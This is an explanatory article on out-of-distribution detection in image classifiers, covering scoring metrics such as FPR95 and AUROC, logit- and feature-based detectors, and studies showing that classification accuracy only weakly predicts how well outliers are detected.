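# Why classification accuracy is a weak guide to out-of-distribution detection in vision models

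## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising images that belong to none of the classes a deployed image classifier was trained on. A classifier with 1,000 classes assigns one of those labels to every image, even if the image shows a species missing from the training set or is only camera noise. The common remedy is to also compute a score for how familiar each image looks, and to send the least familiar images to a person or a cautious fallback procedure. Engineers usually choose a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, and many expect a more accurate classifier to be better at out-of-distribution detection too.

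That expectation fails for two widely used models. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network design, from the software library torchvision. The library's developers trained the two versions differently. The newer version was more accurate on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, at 80.92% compared with 76.18% for the older one. But its detection error (a false-positive rate, explained below, for which lower is better) was also higher, at 84.75% compared with 53.02%.

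### Familiar images, outliers and the threshold

In-distribution (ID) images come from the classes and the kind of data on which the classifier trained. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image, or outlier, here means an image whose true class is not among the training classes. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, formally define the ID and OOD label sets as having no labels in common. They describe the images a deployed model receives as a mixture of both kinds, in a proportion unknown beforehand. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name of the task to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

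A detector consists of a score and a threshold. The detection score S(x) gives each image x a number, higher meaning more likely ID, and the threshold λ turns the number into a decision:

accept x as ID if S(x) ≥ λ; reject x as an outlier if S(x) < λ.

Developers usually set λ using only ID images, at the value that accepts 95% of them, because they rarely have a representative sample of future outliers. All the detectors in this section are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

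Whether the detector accepts an image is scored separately from whether the classifier labels it correctly. If beagles are a training class and the classifier mistakes a beagle for a basset hound, its accuracy falls, but the detector is still correct to accept the photograph.

### Measuring errors: a ten-image example

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that the detector accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of outliers that it accepts. Suppose that, with model A, five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and five outliers score 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 6, the detector accepts four of the five ID images and no outliers, so the TPR is 80% and the FPR is 0%.

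FPR95 is the FPR at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. With five ID images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 3. That threshold also accepts two of the five outliers, with scores of 5 and 4, so FPR95 is 40%. Without the ID image that scored 3, it would be 0%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from high to low. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the area under it is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. In the example, the ID image scores higher in 23 of the 25 possible pairs of one ID image and one outlier, so AUROC is 92%. In the other two pairs, the ID image with a score of 3 falls below the outliers with scores of 4 and 5.

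Model B scores the same ten images, giving the ID images 9, 7, 6, 5 and 4 and the outliers 8, 3, 2, 1 and 0. One outlier scores higher than four of the ID images, and the rest score lower than all five. Model B's AUROC is 21 out of 25, or 84%, which is worse than model A's, but its FPR95 of 20% is better. The two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders because AUROC averages over every threshold, while FPR95 uses only one.

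FPR95 can also mislead because papers and software disagree about which class is "positive". Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ID images as positive, the convention used so far. The Python library pytorch-ood, in its *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, labels outliers as positive. Under that labelling, a 95% true-positive rate means catching 95% of the outliers, and the false positives are ID images that are wrongly rejected. In the example, the threshold must then be high enough to reject all five outliers, so model A wrongly rejects one ID image and model B wrongly rejects four.

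| | AUROC | FPR95, ID images positive | FPR95, outliers positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 40% | 20% |
| Model B | 84% | 20% | 80% |

The swap reverses the ranking of the two models on FPR95 but does not change AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that reversing both the labels and the sign of the score does not change how often one group outranks the other. FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same convention, which papers do not always state. Xiong and colleagues, for example, label their columns "FPR@95" without naming the positive class. This matters little for the two ResNet-50 models, since AUROC also favours the older version. From here on, FPR95 means the share of outliers accepted, unless noted otherwise.

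Neither measure depends on how common outliers are. A detector with an FPR95 of 40% would let through about four outliers on a day with ten and about 4,000 on a day with 10,000. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does vary with the proportion of outliers in the test set. Later work mostly compares models by AUROC and FPR95.

### Scores computed from the logits

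A classifier's last layer produces one raw number, a logit, for each class. Write vₖ for the logit of class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The oldest score used here is the **maximum softmax probability**, S(x) = maxₖ pₖ, which is the classifier's confidence in its preferred label. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline but warned that the number means little by itself. Their network for handwritten digits gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. But a detector only needs to rank the images correctly, and the network gave real digits even higher confidence, so the score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 90%.

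Softmax confidence is less reliable when a classifier has many similar classes. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues observed that a large classifier often spreads its probability over several similar classes, so an ID image can get low confidence just because its exact class is hard to determine. They proposed the **maximum logit**, S(x) = maxₖ vₖ, which is the largest class score before softmax normalizes the scores. The paper negates this score so that higher means more anomalous. Compared with softmax confidence, the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and from 85.2% to 87.2% for one trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, the gain was only 0.14 points.

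The **energy score** takes all the logits into account:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

The exponential gives the largest logit most of the weight, so the energy score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit that goes up a little when several classes respond strongly. Liu and colleagues define energy as the negative of this quantity, so ID images have low energy. They also derive how it relates to softmax confidence:

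log maxₖ pₖ = maxₖ vₖ − log Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Both terms on the right tend to be larger for ID images than for outliers, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference a detector needs.

In an invented three-class example, an image with logits of 10, 2 and 1 and another with logits of 4, −4 and −5 both have a softmax confidence of 0.9995, because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Their maximum logits differ (10 against 4), and so do their energy scores. A third image has logits of 10, 10 and 1, which might happen if two of the classes are similar dog breeds. Its softmax confidence is only 0.50, but its maximum logit is still 10, and its energy score of 10.69 is higher than the first image's.

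Liu and colleagues give a real example of such a pair. The same classifier assigned a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six sets of outliers, switching from softmax confidence to energy lowered average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%, and it fell on two of the six sets, so the apparent size of the improvement depends a good deal on the measure.

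### Scores computed from the features

Feature-based detectors use the layer just before the logits, where the network represents each image as a list of activations called its feature vector. Images of the same class tend to have feature vectors that are close together, so an image whose vector is far from those of all the training images is likely an outlier.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply this idea directly. They scale every feature vector to length 1, store the vectors of the training images, and measure how far a new image's vector z lies from its **k-th nearest neighbour** z₍ₖ₎ among them:

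S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The minus sign gives higher scores to images close to the training data. Using the distance to, say, the 50th-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one odd training image from giving an outlier a high score. In this formula k counts neighbours, though elsewhere it stands for a class. The scaling is important because distances between an ordinary classifier's unscaled features did not work well in their tests.

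The **Mahalanobis distance** replaces the stored images with a summary of each class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, model each class as a Gaussian cloud of feature vectors with its own centre μₖ and a spread, the covariance matrix C, that all classes share. For an image with feature vector f,

MDₖ = (f − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μₖ), and S(x) = −minₖ MDₖ.

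The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class centre, scaled by how much the training images vary in each direction, so a given step counts for more in directions where they vary less. Lee and colleagues report the share of outliers rejected at 95% TPR, which is 100% minus FPR95. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on images of house numbers, the share was 32.47% with softmax confidence and 54.51% with the plain distance. It reached 96.42% when they also slightly changed the input image and combined distances from several layers, so results labelled "Mahalanobis" can come from rather different detectors.

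Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that the distance does well on far outliers, which look very different from the training classes, and often fails on near ones, which resemble them. They trace the failure to the way the distance adds up over directions in feature space. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and tested on CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, about 120 directions separated the two groups. In the remaining directions outliers looked just like ID images, and the many small contributions from these swamped the useful ones. The **relative Mahalanobis distance** subtracts a background term:

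S(x) = −minₖ (MDₖ − MD₀)

MD₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian that Ren and colleagues fit to all the training images, ignoring their classes. In directions unrelated to class, MDₖ and MD₀ are nearly equal and cancel. The remaining difference measures whether an image fits a particular class better than it fits the training data as a whole. On the CIFAR-100 test, AUROC rose from 74.91% to 81.01%, slightly above the 80.14% for softmax confidence.

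Activation-clipping detectors combine both approaches. The best-known one, *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), caps every feature at an upper limit, for example the 90th percentile of ID activations, and then computes a logit-based score such as energy from the capped features.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* shows how much the choice of score matters by comparing several on a single CIFAR-10 classifier. Average FPR95 was 57.67% with softmax confidence, 38.02% with energy, 37.94% with the Mahalanobis distance and 29.15% with nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 94.21% in every case, since none of these scores alters the classifier. A claim that a model "detects outliers well" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the score.

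### Comparing two orderings of many models

To ask whether accuracy and detection go together, researchers measure both on a collection of models and compute a correlation. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Spearman's rho, which Krumpl and colleagues report, ranks the models once by accuracy and once by detection and compares the ranks. With n models, no ties, and d for the difference between a model's two ranks,

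ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It is the share of model pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose four models have accuracies of 70, 74, 76 and 80% and AUROCs of 80, 85, 88 and 83%. Their ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 by accuracy and 1, 3, 4, 2 by AUROC, which gives a rho of 0.4. If the same models have FPR95 values of 60, 50, 40 and 55%, rho between accuracy and FPR95 is −0.4. The sign changes because a good detector has a high AUROC but a low FPR95, so if more accurate models detect better, accuracy correlates positively with AUROC and negatively with FPR95. In real data the two correlations will seldom be exactly equal in size, because the two measures can rank models differently, as they do for models A and B.

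A rank correlation also does not measure the size of differences, so a gap of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gap of ten points. A value near zero can mean that accuracy and detection are unrelated, or that detection improves up to some accuracy and then gets worse. Only a plot of the models can show which is the case.

### Accuracy on shifted images is a different question

Researchers also use "out-of-distribution" for images of the *same* classes under changed conditions, such as new cameras, other hospitals, or a test set collected again years later. Studies of these shifts test whether models that are more accurate on familiar images are also more accurate on the shifted ones. Their best-known result is easy to mistake for one about detection.

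In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models and found that accuracy on familiar images often predicts accuracy on shifted ones. They plotted the two accuracies against each other after rescaling both axes with a standard statistical transformation. For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of photographs for the same classes, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). Similar lines appeared for satellite pictures from later years and, less tightly, for wildlife photographs from new camera locations. One exception was Camelyon17, where the task is to spot tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training set. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

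In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals in Camelyon17 can go with lower accuracy on the new one. They retrained the last layer of ten networks 100 times each, varying the random seed and the length of training, and saw this inverse pattern within most of the networks. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only one training length, the results formed a vertical band instead, which they think is why earlier studies missed the pattern. They also found inverse patterns on four of five other datasets, one of which consists of text. They attribute these patterns to cues, such as the background of a photograph, that go with one class in the training data and another in the shifted data, so that relying on them raises accuracy on the former and lowers it on the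 latter. They add that it is hard to estimate how common such cases are.

Neither study measured detection. A shifted image still has a correct label, which the classifier should predict. An outlier belongs to none of the training classes, so accuracy is undefined for it, and the detector should reject it. The same system may have to meet both requirements. For example, a classifier of dog breeds should recognise a beagle in poor light, and its detector should reject a fox in good light. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet, has a standard test for detection alone and a separate "full-spectrum" test that covers both requirements together.

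## Why accuracy does not fix the false-positive rate

Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest for each ID image, not on the size of that logit or on any outliers. FPR95 depends on the sizes of the scores. It is the share of outliers that score at or above the threshold met by 95% of ID images. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so the 500 with the lowest scores determine the threshold. FPR95 would be the same whether the other 9,500 scored just above the threshold or far above it.

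A classifier can therefore become more accurate while its detection scores stay the same. Suppose a photograph of a beagle gets a logit of 5.0 for "beagle" and 5.1 for "basset hound". If further training swaps the two numbers, the label becomes correct, but the maximum logit is still 5.1. Softmax confidence and energy also stay the same, because none of these scores depends on which class a logit belongs to. In principle, such swaps could raise a classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% without moving any image across the detection threshold.

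### Changing the scores without changing the labels

The reverse is also possible. Take any classifier and multiply all the logits of each image x by a positive factor s(x), which may differ from image to image. The largest logit remains the largest, so every label stays the same, and so does accuracy. But the maximum logit becomes s(x) · maxₖ vₖ. If it was positive to begin with, the choice

s(x) = t(x) / maxₖ vₖ

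turns it into any positive number t(x). Setting t to 2 for every ID image and to 1 for every outlier gives an FPR95 of 0%. Exchanging the two values gives 100%. Any accuracy is thus compatible with any FPR95. (Where the maximum logit is negative, adding a constant to all of that image's logits first makes it positive, again without changing the label.)

Suppose a classifier with three dog breeds gives a beagle logits of 8, 2 and 1, and a fox logits of 6, 3 and 1. The beagle has the higher maximum logit, as it should. Halving the beagle's logits and doubling the fox's leaves both predicted labels unchanged, but the fox's maximum logit is now 12 and the beagle's only 4. Softmax confidence also changes order, falling from 0.997 to 0.926 for the beagle and rising from 0.946 to 0.997 for the fox. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*,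 prove that multiplying an image's logits by a number above 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers the softmax confidence in it.

This argument only establishes what is possible, since choosing the ideal factors would require knowing which images are outliers. But a detector can estimate useful factors from the features. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use

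s(x) = (sum of all features / sum of the largest 5% of features)²

and then compute the energy score from the scaled logits. Outliers often produce a few abnormally high activations, which make up more of the total and so reduce the factor. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average FPR95 over four sets of outliers was 58.41% with the ordinary energy score and 19.92% with the scaled one. AUROC was 86.17% and 95.77%. For MobileNetV2, a smaller network, scaling lowered FPR95 from 62.39% to 32.65%. None of this improvement can come from accuracy, because the method does not change any label.

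Scaling every image's logits by the same factor can change how images rank by softmax confidence, even though it doesn't change how they rank by maximum logit. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) divides all logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Detection improved as T grew, until further increases made little difference. The paper's explanation is that the logits below the top one tend to be more spread out for ID images than for outliers. At an ordinary temperature, this spread lowers softmax confidence, which hurts detection, and a high temperature removes the effect.

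In an invented example, an ID image has logits of 10, 9 and 0, and an outlier has logits of 10, 7 and 7. At T = 1, the ID image has a confidence of 0.73 and the outlier 0.91, because the ID image's top two logits are close. At T = 10, the confidences are 0.44 and 0.40, so the ID image correctly scores higher.

Training can also change the size of the logits with little effect on accuracy. The usual training objective, cross-entropy loss, rewards a high probability for the correct class. Wei and colleagues point out that once a classifier labels a training image correctly, it can still reduce the loss by scaling up all the image's logits. In their measurements, the logits grew during training for both ID images and outliers. Their remedy, LogitNorm, rescales each image's logits to a fixed length during training, so only their relative sizes matter.

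LogitNorm reduced average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 49.52% to 15.65%, with softmax confidence as the score, while maintaining accuracy. In one example, an ordinary classifier gave both an ID image and an outlier a confidence of 1.0, while a classifier trained with LogitNorm gave them 0.66 and 0.14. This is a stronger practical case than scaling the logits of a trained classifier, because it compares two usable classifiers with similar accuracy whose FPR95 differs by more than 30 points.

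### How the spread of scores affects FPR95

FPR95 also depends heavily on how widely the ID scores vary. Suppose the ID scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the outlier scores follow one with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. Five per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, so the threshold is 3 − 1.645 = 1.355. About 9% of outliers score above this threshold, so FPR95 is about 9%, while AUROC is 98%.

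For any two normal distributions with means μ and standard deviations σ, the formulas are

λ = μ(ID) − 1.645 σ(ID)

FPR95 = 1 − Φ((λ − μ(OOD)) / σ(OOD))

AUROC = Φ((μ(ID) − μ(OOD)) / √(σ(ID)² + σ(OOD)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table keeps the means at 3 and 0 and changes only the spreads.

| Standard deviation of ID scores | Standard deviation of outlier scores | Threshold | FPR95 | AUROC |
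|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 9% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.53 | 30% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.36 | 18% | 95% |

Widening the spread of the ID scores more than triples FPR95, while AUROC falls by only three points. Widening the spread of the outlier scores instead gives the same AUROC but a much lower FPR95, because the threshold does not move. Accuracy does not appear in the formulas, so each row could describe a classifier of any accuracy.

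Real detectors show a similar effect at stricter thresholds. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images from a prototype food-sorting machine and compares 22 detectors on it. Nearest neighbours has an AUROC of 91.77% and an FPR95 of 29.14%, close to the 91.33% and 31.96% of OpenMax, an older method based on distances between logits. When the threshold has to accept 99% of ID images instead of 95%, nearest neighbours accepts 49.37% of outliers and OpenMax accepts 71.37%. A factory that can discard only 1% of its good almonds would have reason to prefer nearest neighbours, although the two methods have almost the same AUROC.

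### Why some correlation is still likely

More accurate models may still usually detect outliers better. One reason to expect this is that many detectors give lower scores to ID images that the classifier gets wrong, and a more accurate classifier gets fewer of them wrong.

AUROC makes this easy to calculate, because it compares a random ID image with a random outlier. With accuracy a, the ID image is one that the classifier labels correctly with probability a. Therefore

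AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs. OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong vs. OOD).

Krumpl and colleagues measured both terms on the right side of the equation for 56 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways on ImageNet. The table below uses their averages for three detectors, including GRAM, which compares correlations among features at many layers of the network with the range seen in the training images. The last three columns show the equation's results at accuracies of 76% and 80%, with the two measured values held fixed.

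| Detector | Correct vs. OOD | Wrong vs. OOD | AUROC at 76% accuracy | AUROC at 80% accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72% | 67.70% | 85.20% | 86.12% | 0.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.13% | 83.96% | 87.89% | 88.10% | 0.2 |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 89.67% | 89.67% | 0.0 |

Raising ImageNet accuracy by four points is a considerable improvement, but it adds less than one point of AUROC even for softmax confidence. It adds nothing for GRAM, because GRAM separates correctly classified and misclassified images from outliers equally well.

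Other effects can easily outweigh such small gains. The newer torchvision ResNet-50 is 4.74 points more accurate than the older one, which by this calculation should raise AUROC with softmax confidence by about 1.1 points. Yet Xiong and colleagues found a lower AUROC for the newer model. If the older model's detector did at least as well on correctly classified images as on misclassified ones, the equation implies that the newer model was worse at separating outliers from correctly classified images, misclassified images or both. Training recipes can cause this by changing the logits, as discussed in a later section.

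Holding the two values fixed is also generous, because the images that a better classifier newly gets right are probably not typical of its former mistakes. Suppose five ID images outscore 60%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 100% of outliers, and the classifier mislabels the first two. AUROC is 95% for the correct images, 70% for the wrong ones and 85% overall. If the classifier now labels the second image correctly without changing any score, AUROC falls to 91.25% for the correct images and 60% for the wrong one, while overall AUROC stays at 85%. The four extra points in the table therefore produce a gain only if the scores of the newly correct images also rise.

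For FPR95, the mix of correct and wrong images affects the threshold. Let F(correct, λ) and F(wrong, λ) be the shares of correct and wrong ID images that score below λ. The threshold is the value of λ at which

a × F(correct, λ) + (1 − a) × F(wrong, λ) = 0.05.

The effect of accuracy is greatest when the lowest 5% of ID scores all belong to misclassified images. F(correct, λ) is then zero, and F(wrong, λ) = 0.05 / (1 − a). At 76% accuracy, the threshold lies at the 21st percentile of the misclassified images' scores. At 80%, it lies at the 25th, and this higher threshold rejects more outliers.

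How much the extra accuracy lowers the false-positive rate depends on the scores. If scores follow N(1,1) for misclassified images and N(0,1) for outliers, and all correctly classified images score above the threshold, the extra four points of accuracy raise the threshold from 0.19 to 0.33 and lower FPR95 from about 43% to 37%. That is a useful gain, but a drop of only 0.14 in the average score of misclassified images would cancel it. If correctly classified and misclassified images have the same distribution of scores, as they nearly do with GRAM, the threshold does not depend on accuracy.

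Accuracy and detection can also rise or fall together because they share a cause, such as the amount of training data. When *ICONIC-444* trained a small ResNet on fewer and fewer pictures of almonds, accuracy fell and average FPR95 rose. FPR95 rose more steeply for outliers from the sorting machine, which look more like the almonds, than for ordinary photographs and artificial patterns.

### Do detectors mainly spot misclassified images?

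Researchers disagree about how much of the link between accuracy and detection comes from how detectors treat images that the classifier gets wrong. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, argue that a good part of it does. They trained 396 classifiers on small pictures and on photographs of clothing, mostly with 9% to 40% of the training labels wrong. They tested 20 post-hoc detectors on seven sets of outliers, with correct labels for evaluation.

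Accuracy correlated with AUROC for these detectors, most strongly for softmax confidence and generally less for detectors that use earlier layers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured how well the detectors separated outliers from the ID images that the classifier had mislabelled. The median AUROC of softmax confidence was then about 50%, which is no better than chance. Only four detectors had a median of at least 60%, all of them using features: GRAM, two versions of the Mahalanobis distance, and ViM, which combines features with logits. None of the others exceeded 55%. For every detector, AUROC on the mislabelled images had little or no correlation with accuracy. More accurate classifiers made fewer mistakes that could be confused with outliers, but the detectors were hardly better at telling the remaining mistakes from outliers.

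In the same experiments, for a given dataset and share of wrong labels, the kind of labelling error made little difference to accuracy but did affect detection. On CIFAR-100 with about 40% wrong labels, the energy score's best AUROC was 73.65% when the errors came from human annotators and 67.42% when they were spread at random over all images and classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that random errors prevent a classifier from learning which images should get low confidence, so it becomes less confident about all ID images.

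Krumpl and colleagues tested the argument on their ImageNet models and reached a different conclusion. AUROC on correctly classified images and AUROC on misclassified images had a rank correlation of 0.87. They take this to mean that detectors which separate correctly classified images from outliers generally remain effective on misclassified ones. On the standard ResNet-50, all 21 detectors also did significantly better than chance at separating misclassified images from outliers. They therefore reject the idea that these methods only detect classification failures. They also found at most a weak correlation between accuracy and AUROC, whether they used all in-distribution images, only the correctly classified ones or only the misclassified ones.

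The correlation of 0.87 is weaker evidence than it appears. Both AUROCs use the same outliers, so a model that gives outliers unusually low scores will do well on both. The correlation also does not measure the gap between the two AUROCs. Krumpl and colleagues report a persistent gap of about 10 points between correctly and incorrectly classified images, and for softmax confidence the averages in the table differ by 23 points. The better-than-chance results on the standard model are more persuasive, because they contradict the strong claim that detectors cannot separate mistakes from outliers.

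The two studies also cover different conditions, which can explain much of the disagreement. Wrong training labels can reduce accuracy by tens of points, while most of the models that Krumpl and colleagues tested have accuracies between 73% and 81%. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on correct images and 50% on wrong ones. By the equation above, losing 30 points of accuracy lowers AUROC by 12 points, while losing 4 points lowers it by only 1.6. The same mechanism would likely produce a strong correlation in one study and almost none in the other, especially if training recipes also change the scores.

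The problem also appears in larger, pretrained networks. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeated their test with ResNet-50 models that were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on half the classes in a bird or aircraft dataset, with the remaining classes used as outliers. Again, all 20 detectors separated mistakes from outliers poorly, and wrong training labels made this worse. Unseen bird species are hard to detect as outliers, whereas the averages of Krumpl and colleagues also include handwritten digits and artificial patterns, which are easier to detect.

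Models trained with MixUp or CutMix, two ways of combining training images, were an exception in the ImageNet experiments. They had about the same AUROC on correctly and incorrectly classified images with every detector, so a change in their share of mistakes would barely affect AUROC. GRAM handles mistakes well on average, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that its performance depended strongly on the network design. It worked best on a ResNet and often did worse than chance on two other designs.

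Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance from the training images in feature space is the same as being an outlier. A classifier can be uncertain which of two breeds a blurred beagle is, although beagles are a training class, and a fox can have features close to a dog's even when foxes are not a training class. The paper attributes these errors to what the detectors measure, and argues that larger models and more training data do not remove the mismatch.

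Whether confusing mistakes with outliers is a defect depends on what the system is for. A detector scores better on AUROC and FPR95 if it accepts a beagle that the classifier has mislabelled, but someone who only wants correct labels would rather the detector rejected it. Softmax confidence is much better suited to that purpose. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separated correctly from incorrectly classified ID images with an AUROC of 84.75%, compared with 63.15% for nearest neighbours and 50.03%, or chance, for GRAM. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which outlier detection methods did poorly at finding misclassified images.

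*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most evaluations treat the two tasks separately, and argues for testing them together because a deployed system encounters both kinds of image. Such a test would credit a detector for rejecting the mislabelled beagle, and GRAM would lose some of the advantage it has when only outliers count.

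## Studies in which accuracy and detection rise together

Two comparisons published between 2021 and 2023 found that more accurate classifiers usually detect outliers better. Later studies that varied one factor at a time have qualified this conclusion, but the correlations are strong, and one of the two teams used them to build better detectors.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that must label images of known classes and reject images of unknown ones. The usual test splits a single dataset, with some classes for training and the rest as outliers, so known and unknown images look alike in size, style and quality and differ mainly in what they show. The team found that more accurate classifiers were better at detecting unknown classes, though one might expect such classifiers to have specialised too much in their own classes to notice new ones.

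### Held-out classes and small networks

The first experiment trained a small convolutional network in three ways. One was ordinary cross-entropy training, with softmax confidence as the score. The other two were versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns points in feature space representing what each class is *not*. On each of three ten-class datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10), the networks trained on six classes and had to reject the other four. In another test, they trained on four CIFAR-10 classes and had to reject 50 classes from CIFAR-100. In the hardest test, they trained on 20 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and had to reject the other 180.

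Accuracy and AUROC had a Pearson correlation of 0.95, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how closely points follow a straight line. But this figure pools all the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and an unseen digit is easy to reject, while TinyImageNet is difficult in both respects. Some of the correlation therefore reflects how hard the datasets are, which doesn't help in choosing between two models for the same task.

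A second experiment avoids this problem by improving the training of one network on TinyImageNet step by step. The table shows the main steps, using the maximum logit as the detection score. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, random crops | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| The same with stronger augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
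| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| The same with learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five such networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and detection across all the settings they tried. They also chose the strength of augmentation and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out images of the known classes, without looking at any outliers, and this produced a better detector.

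However, the two measures did not improve in proportion. Accuracy is 13.4 points higher in the second row than in the first, but AUROC is only 5.2 points higher. Label smoothing, which trains the network to predict less extreme probabilities, added 1.7 points of accuracy and 4.6 points of AUROC. It probably helped detection in some way beyond raising accuracy, though a later section covers cases in which it makes detection worse.

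### Better training for simple detectors

Vaze and colleagues then used improved training on all the standard tests and compared the results with the figures earlier papers reported for softmax confidence. The table gives AUROC.

| Known classes and outliers | Softmax, earlier figure | Softmax, better training | Maximum logit, better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 and 4 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
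| House numbers, 6 and 4 | 88.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 6 and 4 | 67.7% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4 and 10 | 81.6% | 95.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4 and 50 | 80.5% | 94.0% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 20 and 180 | 57.7% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

Better training alone raised the average score for softmax confidence by about 14 points, and switching to the maximum logit added less than two more. With better training, the maximum-logit detector beat the best earlier results on four of the six tests. The stronger version of ARPL, given similar training, had an average only 0.03 points different from the maximum logit's. Researchers may therefore have credited specialised detection methods with gains that came from better-trained classifiers.

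The improvement is large partly because the earlier softmax figures came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. On TinyImageNet, 100 epochs of basic training raised AUROC from 57.7% to 68.9%, almost half of the total gain. Going from an undertrained network to a well-trained one is a much bigger change than going from one good ImageNet classifier to another.

### Larger networks, and why accuracy might help

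Vaze and colleagues tested trained ImageNet classifiers of several designs on outliers from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes the 1,000 standard classes and many others. They selected 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" outlier classes by their distance from the standard classes in ImageNet's tree of categories. The Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.63 for the easy classes and 0.88 for the hard ones. Among ResNets alone, it was 1.00 and 0.99, respectively.

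They offer two explanations. One is calibration, meaning that a classifier's confidence matches its chance of being right. In theory, cross-entropy training on unlimited data gives perfect calibration. If more accurate classifiers come closer to that ideal, their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of an outlier. But calibration describes confidence only on ID images, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be confident about outliers.

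Their other explanation has more direct support. On CIFAR-10, they found that feature vectors lengthened much more during training for known classes than for unknown ones. Cross-entropy is lower when vectors are long for images that the network classifies correctly and short for images that could belong to several classes. If outliers resemble the uncertain images, further training widens the gap. The maximum logit preserves this difference in length, while softmax removes much of it.

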